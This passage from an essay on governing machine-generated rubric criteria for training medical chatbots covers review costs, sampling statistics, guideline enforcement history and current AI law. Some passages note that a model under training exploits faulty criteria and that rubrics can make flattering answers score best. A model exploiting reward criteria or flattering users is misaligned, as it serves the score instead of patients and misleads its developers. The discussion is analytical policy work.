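Other medical bodies have settled on similar rules. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out the position of four organisations that publish systematic reviews, including Cochrane. They support a set of recommendations known as RAISE. Authors remain responsible for the whole review, and they must declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgement. The declaration covers the tool's name and version, the date, the purpose, the evidence that it works, its limits, and any interest the authors have in it. Where practical, they should also publish their prompts. Choosing a criterion's weight would clearly count as a judgement, unlike correcting spelling.

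The statement cites an estimate that a person screening abstracts alone wrongly excludes 13% of relevant studies, and suggests that a model could serve as a second reader.

NICE's *Use of AI in evidence generation* (2024) applies to companies and others that submit evidence to NICE. They should use AI only where it has demonstrable value, and to support human involvement rather than replace it. If a simpler and more explainable method might be good enough, they should present that first. There is less guidance on the use of AI in NICE's own work. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Care and consideration* (2026), a report written with NICE, there is limited regulation or guidance for many of the ways public bodies might use AI.

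All these rules make a person or an organisation responsible for what the machine produced. That is reasonable for one systematic review, but nobody can vouch for each of 50,000 criteria. A named person could instead be responsible for the choice of generator, the list of sources, the prompt and the error rate in a random sample.

Rules for quality measures are closest to the situation in training, because the scores have consequences. *Quality Measures Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) Methods* (2025), a draft from the National Quality Forum, a Joint Commission affiliate, covers measures that use AI, for example to read doctors' notes and check whether a patient received a certain treatment. With a rubric, the judge does this work, so the draft is more useful for judges than for generators.

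The draft recommends a standard label that describes the AI, the data behind it and its test results. Developers should also design the measure so hospitals can't easily improve their scores by manipulating the data. Before any score affects payment or publication, the organisation in charge can run a trial period in which hospitals report results without consequences. If the measure or its AI later changes significantly, the measure may have to go back to an earlier stage.

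AI developers could copy the trial period at little risk. They would score the model's answers on new criteria without adding the results to the reward, then look at which answers the criteria favour. This would expose criteria that favour the wrong answers from the start, but not those that the model learns to exploit only once they count toward the reward.

### The case against copying guideline procedure

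A developer could accept all this and still refuse to copy guideline procedure, arguing that it is slow and protects bad criteria. Lin and colleagues put the typical interval between guideline updates at more than two years, during which a company may release several generations of models. Formal approval also makes a criterion look trustworthy, so staff may hesitate to delete one that has a source, two signatures and a version number. The European cardiologists had procedures, yet their beta-blocker advice stayed in place for 32 months after the first Erasmus findings.

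People can also follow procedure to protect themselves. Kaul and Khurshid point out that following a guideline can help an American doctor defend against a malpractice claim, while departing from it doesn't in itself prove negligence. That encourages advice that is easy to defend, even when other advice would be better. A company could likewise use its approved rubrics to defend itself after its chatbot had harmed someone. And since a generator can fill in any form in seconds, the paperwork might show only that somebody asked for it. On this view, a company would do better to keep no records, throw out any rubric that causes trouble and generate a new one overnight.

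The objection is right about some procedures, but the cataract update shows that most of the delay comes from gathering and combining evidence. Before its committee met, the human group spent 130 hours screening studies and extracting and combining their data, and eight hours grading the evidence. Models can already do much of the screening and data work, which leaves experts time for the judgements that the controls are meant to protect.

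Generating a new rubric overnight also fails if the fault lies in the source guideline. A generator that works from the same guideline will produce the same bad advice in different words, and without a record, nobody will know why it keeps coming back. To address misplaced authority, criteria should be easier to remove than to approve, so that one reviewer with a good reason can suspend a criterion that needed three people to approve it.

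Developers can test whether a control is more than paperwork. They could plant 50 faulty criteria among 1,000 ordinary ones and count how many each check finds. Some of the faulty criteria could name the wrong patient group, some could rely on a withdrawn guideline, and some could reverse the advice. A good result would not prove that the system is safe, because planted faults can't represent errors that nobody has thought of. A bad result would still help developers decide which checks to keep. For example, if the source check finds 40 of the 50 and the approval meeting finds none of the other ten, the developer can drop the meeting from the process.

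## What the controls would cost and who could enforce them

A check that catches planted faults may still cost too much to run on every criterion. HealthBench, with 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians, gives a sense of the scale. If a reviewer needs four minutes to read a criterion, look at its source and decide, a full review takes

$$\frac{48{,}562 \times 4}{60} \approx 3{,}240 \text{ hours}$$

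The work would take about 3,240 hours, which is about 12 hours for each of the 262 physicians or eight weeks of full-time work for a team of ten. At an assumed $150 an hour, it would cost about $486,000.

Four minutes per criterion may be too low. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese test of medical chatbots with 2,500 cases and 30 criteria for each. A physician took 8 to 16 hours to write a case, and an independent check took another two to four hours, or four to eight minutes per criterion, including time to read the case and a reference answer. The researchers estimate that the whole set cost roughly RMB 1.6 million, or RMB 21 per criterion. Combined with the hours they report, this implies pay of only RMB 40 to 46 an hour, so the estimate is a poor guide to costs elsewhere.

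A company that trains leading models can easily afford to spend half a million dollars on a single review. But a generator can rewrite the whole set of criteria overnight. If it did so every month, the company would need about 20 full-time reviewers, or 40 if two people had to read each criterion.

### What a clean sample proves

Reading 300 randomly chosen criteria takes only 20 hours. Suppose the reviewers find nothing wrong with any of them. If 1% of the full set were defective, the chance of such a clean sample would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, which is about 5%. The reviewers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the defect rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call the general version the rule of three:

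$$\text{upper limit on the defect rate} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of criteria in a sample without defects. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

An error rate just below 1% would still mean about 480 faulty criteria. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the reviewers would need to spend 200 hours checking 3,000 criteria and find no faults, and nearly 50 faulty criteria could still remain.

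The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every defect they see. If they notice only half, a clean sample of 300 shows only that the rate is below about 2%, which allows about 970 faulty criteria. Reviewers can estimate roughly how many defects they miss by planting known faults in the sample. They must also draw the criteria individually, because criteria in the same rubric often share a source and tend to be faulty together. Sampling 30 complete rubrics of ten criteria each is more convenient, but it gives less information about the overall rate than 300 criteria drawn individually.

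### Rare and serious defects

A defect rate gives a clumsy sentence the same weight as a lethal instruction. Suppose that 60 of the 48,562 criteria concern strokes and that a generator based 49 of them on an outdated passage. The defect rate for the whole set would be only 0.1%, but 82% of the stroke criteria would be wrong. A random sample of 300 criteria from the whole set would have a 74% chance of including none of the 49.

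Unlike random sampling by a reviewer, training tends to find such weak points, as the experiments with planted judge weaknesses showed, and it can turn a rare defect into a common behaviour.

Average scores for answers hide serious gaps in the same way. One case in Zheng and colleagues' test concerned a cancer patient whose immunotherapy might have inflamed the lungs. The 11 chatbots met 27.6% of the criteria on average, but all of them left out the same specialist tests and the steps for managing the drug's side effects. A developer would learn more from a list of what every model missed than from the average.

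### Three ways to spend the reviewers' time

The developer can read everything, concentrate on the generator, or sort the criteria by how much harm an error could do. The figures below assume that examining the generator's prompt, source list and example answers takes 40 hours, that a tenth of the criteria are high-risk, and that each of those needs eight minutes:

| Approach | Hours | Main weakness |
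|---|---|---|
| Read every criterion | 3,240 | The work starts again whenever the generator rewrites the set |
| Review the generator and sample 300 criteria | 60 | Rare faults get through |
| Read the high-risk tenth and sample 300 of the rest | 670 | Dangerous criteria may end up in the wrong group |

Reviewing the generator is the best value, because one correction to its prompt can prevent hundreds of bad criteria. The developer should do it first. But it can't replace reading the dangerous criteria, since a generator with a sensible prompt and good sources can still get a dose wrong.

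The high-risk group should include any criterion that names a drug or dose, affects how soon someone seeks urgent care, concerns children or pregnancy, or can set a whole score to zero. A criterion's weight is a poor guide to its risk, because the generator may have given a dangerous criterion only one point. If a model does the sorting and misplaces 5% of the high-risk criteria, about 240 of them go unread. Reviewers who sample the low-risk group should therefore look for misplaced criteria as well as wrong ones. They should also score some answers with complete rubrics, because some criteria cause problems only in combination. The three lines about encouraging a user who plans to quit a job would each count as low-risk, but together they made flattering answers score best.

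The largest team in Zheng and colleagues' project closely audited a sample of 10% to 30% of each physician's cases, depending on the quality of that physician's earlier work. A developer could similarly adjust the sample by subject, for example by reading more of the generator's criteria about kidney disease after finding mistakes in them.

Using fewer criteria also saves time. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, condensed physicians' criteria for one part of HealthBench into 29 reusable ones. Software grouped criteria that expressed the same principle, and experts revised the groups. Two experts then checked 500 of the group assignments, a tenth of the total, and reached 95% agreement. A panel could read all 29 criteria in two hours.

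Models trained on the short list did about as well on the physicians' original criteria as models trained directly on those criteria, and better than models trained on rubrics GPT-4.1 wrote for each prompt. However, a model has to choose which of the list's 29 items apply to a question, and its choices matched the human rubrics only 83% of the time, so review would have to cover that step too.

General criteria also leave out much of the medicine. A judge can't learn from "stays faithful to the evidence" which drug is dangerous in pregnancy. In the Chinese test, chatbots met 60.2% of the general criteria, on matters such as communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of the criteria on the medical content of a particular case. A developer who trained only on general criteria would neglect the medical content, where models do worse. The short list is most useful for style and safety rules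 that apply everywhere, and using it for these leaves reviewers more time for specific medical claims.

### Two criteria go through a release check

Zheng and colleagues gave their physicians a list of 73 general criteria to draw on. One asks whether the chatbot recommends medical attention urgently enough, with "call 120" as an example, 120 being China's ambulance number. Another asks whether it avoids unexplained jargon when the user has no medical training. Suppose a generator adapts both for the man with chest pain:

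| Step | "Tells him to call 120 immediately" (+5) | "Explains medical terms in plain language" (+1) | Who already requires something similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source record | Passage from a current heart attack guideline, with the generator, its version and the prompt | "None", with a note that physicians wanted it | The 2011 standards, for a guideline's evidence |
| Grade | Good practice statement, ungraded | Good practice statement, ungraded | The 2011 standards, for recommendations |
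| Reviewer | An emergency doctor and a measurement specialist, either of whom can reject it | Nobody, unless it falls in the sample | The 2011 standards require outside comment; the power to reject is inferred |
| Version | 1.0, expires in one year | 1.0, expires in three years | The 2011 standards require dates; an expiry date for each criterion is inferred |
| Declared interests | The reviewers' own ties, and the companies behind the generator, judge and trained model | The same company declaration | The 2011 and 2015 rules, for people; the declaration for models is inferred |

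The emergency doctor agrees with the advice in the first criterion but rejects its wording, because a user in Madrid should call 112 and an answer that says so would lose five points. The doctor changes "120" to "the local emergency number", and the measurement specialist checks that the judge accepts 120 and 112 where each applies. The developer holds the prompt back until both have finished, then releases it with the corrected criterion.

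The plain-language criterion is adopted without anyone reading it, which is acceptable because a mistake would do little damage and the record makes the criterion easy to withdraw. If a reviewer later finds that the judge penalises the term "heart attack" as jargon, the developer can correct every copy of the criterion.

The existing rules in the table all cover clinical guidelines. Applying them to training criteria is an inference from medicine, even where the wording would hardly need to change. The closest rule for machine-made judgements is from Cochrane and its partner organisations, which requires systematic reviews to declare AI use.

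### Who enforces standards in medicine

For nearly 20 years, American guideline developers who wanted the government to list their work had to meet the entry rules of the National Guideline Clearinghouse. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) ran this public website, which opened in January 1999, according to AHRQ's *About NGC and NQMC*. The early rules were modest. The clearinghouse's *Inclusion Criteria*, in a copy from 2012, required that a guideline have an organisation's sponsorship, come with documents showing a systematic literature search, and have been written or reviewed within the previous five years.

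These rules kept out few guidelines. The Institute of Medicine found nearly 2,700 guidelines on the site in 2011, and the contractor that ran it had identified 25 conditions on which guidelines conflicted. A developer could answer "not stated" to questions about its methods and still have its guideline listed. The Institute's committee wanted that answer to disqualify a guideline.

The Clearinghouse began to apply stricter rules in June 2014. Nix (2015), who led the project at AHRQ, explains in *What a difference a year makes* that developers had to state that the guideline relied on a systematic review, describe the search and the selection of studies, combine the evidence, and show how it led to the recommendations. A separate rule required an assessment of benefits and harms. Nix reported that many guidelines failed in the first year, most often because they did not properly combine the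 evidence. Some developers said they couldn't meet the rules and left. Of the 2,403 summaries on the site, 486 were about to pass the five-year limit, and to stay, most would need an updated guideline that met the new rules.

The Clearinghouse's only sanction was refusing a listing, and a society that left could still publish its guideline and tell its members to follow it. But the rules also helped developers who wanted to comply, because the staff spent many hours showing them what was missing.

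The National Guideline Clearinghouse went offline on 16 July 2018 because its federal funding had ended. Eight months earlier, AHRQ had launched its tool for rating guidelines against the 2011 standards, according to AAFP's *AHRQ* (2018), a notice for family doctors. The notice gives about 1,400 summaries on the site, while Medical Xpress' *Experts address loss of the national guideline clearinghouse* (2018) gives more than 2,000 for June 2018, so it is unclear how many the stricter rules had removed. The American Hospital Association urged the agency to reconsider, and AHA's *ECRI Institute to Continue Providing National Guideline Clearinghouse* (2018) reported that the former contractor planned to continue the service itself. AHRQ has since secured money for a "reimagined" version and begun to gather requirements, according to its *Guidelines and Measures Updates*. A register of AI rubrics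 could disappear just as suddenly if it depended on one agency's budget.

In England, NICE instead accredited the organisations that write guidelines. According to the Institute of Medicine's 2011 description, NICE examined an organisation's procedures and some of its recent work, consulted outside experts and the public, and then let accredited organisations put a mark on their guidelines for three years. The process took six to eight months, and NICE could withdraw the mark.

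The American committee compared certifying organisations with inspecting every finished guideline and with approving the plan for each guideline before work started. It preferred certification because it was the most efficient, although approving each plan would give better protection if an organisation's standards slipped. AI developers face nearly the same choice between reading criteria and approving the process that produces them. But three years would be much too long for a generator's certificate, which should lapse whenever the developer changes the model, the prompt or the list of sources.

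The strongest sanctions in medicine come from laws about money, such as those that tie insurance cover to the federal vaccine committee's advice. The drawback is that such laws make control of the panel much more valuable, as the fight over that committee's members shows. The Institute of Medicine left links to insurance and payment outside the scope of its proposal.

### What AI companies have agreed to

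On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that its four parts are internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

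In December the companies agreed on the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting. None of the dates is a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

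The accord covers model training but does not mention the criteria used in it. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the promise to monitor the "capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. A criterion that rewards a model for recommending the wrong heart drug would be an alignment failure in the ordinary sense, but it is outside the areas listed. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls work as intended, and would have to examine the release check only if the company had chosen to make it one of those controls. Otherwise, the auditor could approve all the controls without seeing a rubric.

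The company also chooses and pays the auditor, much as Lilly paid for the sepsis campaign. The 2011 committee anticipated this problem for guidelines. It wanted interested organisations to fund the certifying body without biasing its decisions or leading the public to think they had. A shared fund that assigned auditors to companies could do this.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and companies can comply with its rules for general-purpose models by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission divides the code into chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, such as those behind the leading chatbots, as its chairs explain in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *AI Act Documents*. According to the law firm BCLP, a company that has signed the code must give the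 EU's AI Office a report on such a model's risks before putting the model on the market.

Gilbert + Tobin, another law firm, lists the four risks that the code names: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyber attacks; and manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions. Rubrics that teach a model to flatter users might count as a source of manipulation if the effect were serious enough. Ordinary errors in medical advice would not fit any of the four.

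The Act's general documentation rules probably cover more. They require providers to describe the training process, their main design choices, and what the model is designed to optimise for. A model trained on rubrics is optimised for rubric scores, so an honest description should mention the rubrics. But a company could probably comply with a few paragraphs about its method, without giving a source, grade or reviewer for any criterion.

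California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, focuses on catastrophic risks. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists its main duties. Developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send risk assessments to the state's emergency office, and report critical safety incidents. Some of these duties apply only to large developers. The attorney general enforces the law (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and penalties can reach $1 million (BillTrack50).

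An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. If a company promised in its framework to review training criteria, the state could presumably enforce that promise, but none of the duties listed above require a company to make one. A separate California law, mentioned in the California Legislature's summary of SB 53, requires developers to publish documentation about their training data. It is debatable whether a rubric counts as training data, since the model learns from the score and usually isn't given the rubric's text.

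A company could meet all these obligations and still train a medical chatbot on 50,000 criteria that no doctor had read. The accord offers the easiest way to change that, because the minimum standards for internal controls are due in January and the companies are writing them now. The companies could add source records and review for high-risk criteria to the standards without waiting for a new law.

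### Disclosure, secrecy and gaming

The cost of writing good rubrics is a sound reason to keep them private if specialists wrote them, but a weaker one if a generator produced them at a thousandth of the cost. The prompt and the source library are then more likely to be the valuable part.

The risk of gaming depends on whether the criteria are used for training or testing. A trained model can exploit a rubric it has never seen, so secrecy gives little protection during training. Publishing test criteria is much more harmful, because anyone could train on them and high scores would then be meaningless. Developers should therefore keep test criteria secret but could be more open about training criteria, at least for medical claims that come from public guidelines anyway.

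Under SB 53, developers can already redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as ZwillGen explains. An auditor could read the full text of the criteria under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the number of criteria, the share with a checked source, the defects found in a sample, and any withdrawn medical criteria.

Zheng and colleagues let anyone download 900 of their cases, with 27,000 criteria, and researchers can request the full set if they agree not to use it commercially. The team keeps its source files and quality-control notes private, partly to protect the physicians' identities. Outsiders can therefore read the criteria but not their full history, which an auditor would also need.

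The same release includes checksums, short codes that are computed from a file and change if anyone alters it. An AI company could publish the checksum of its rubric set before training begins, without revealing any of the text. An auditor who received the files a year later could then confirm that nobody had changed them since. The auditor would also need the training logs to confirm that the company trained on those files and no others.

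Customers could demand such evidence before any regulator does. A hospital group choosing a chatbot for 50 emergency departments could require the checksum, the auditor's summary and prompt notice of withdrawn criteria in its contract. An individual family doctor doesn't have that bargaining power, and neither does the man with chest pain who uses whatever chatbot is on his phone.
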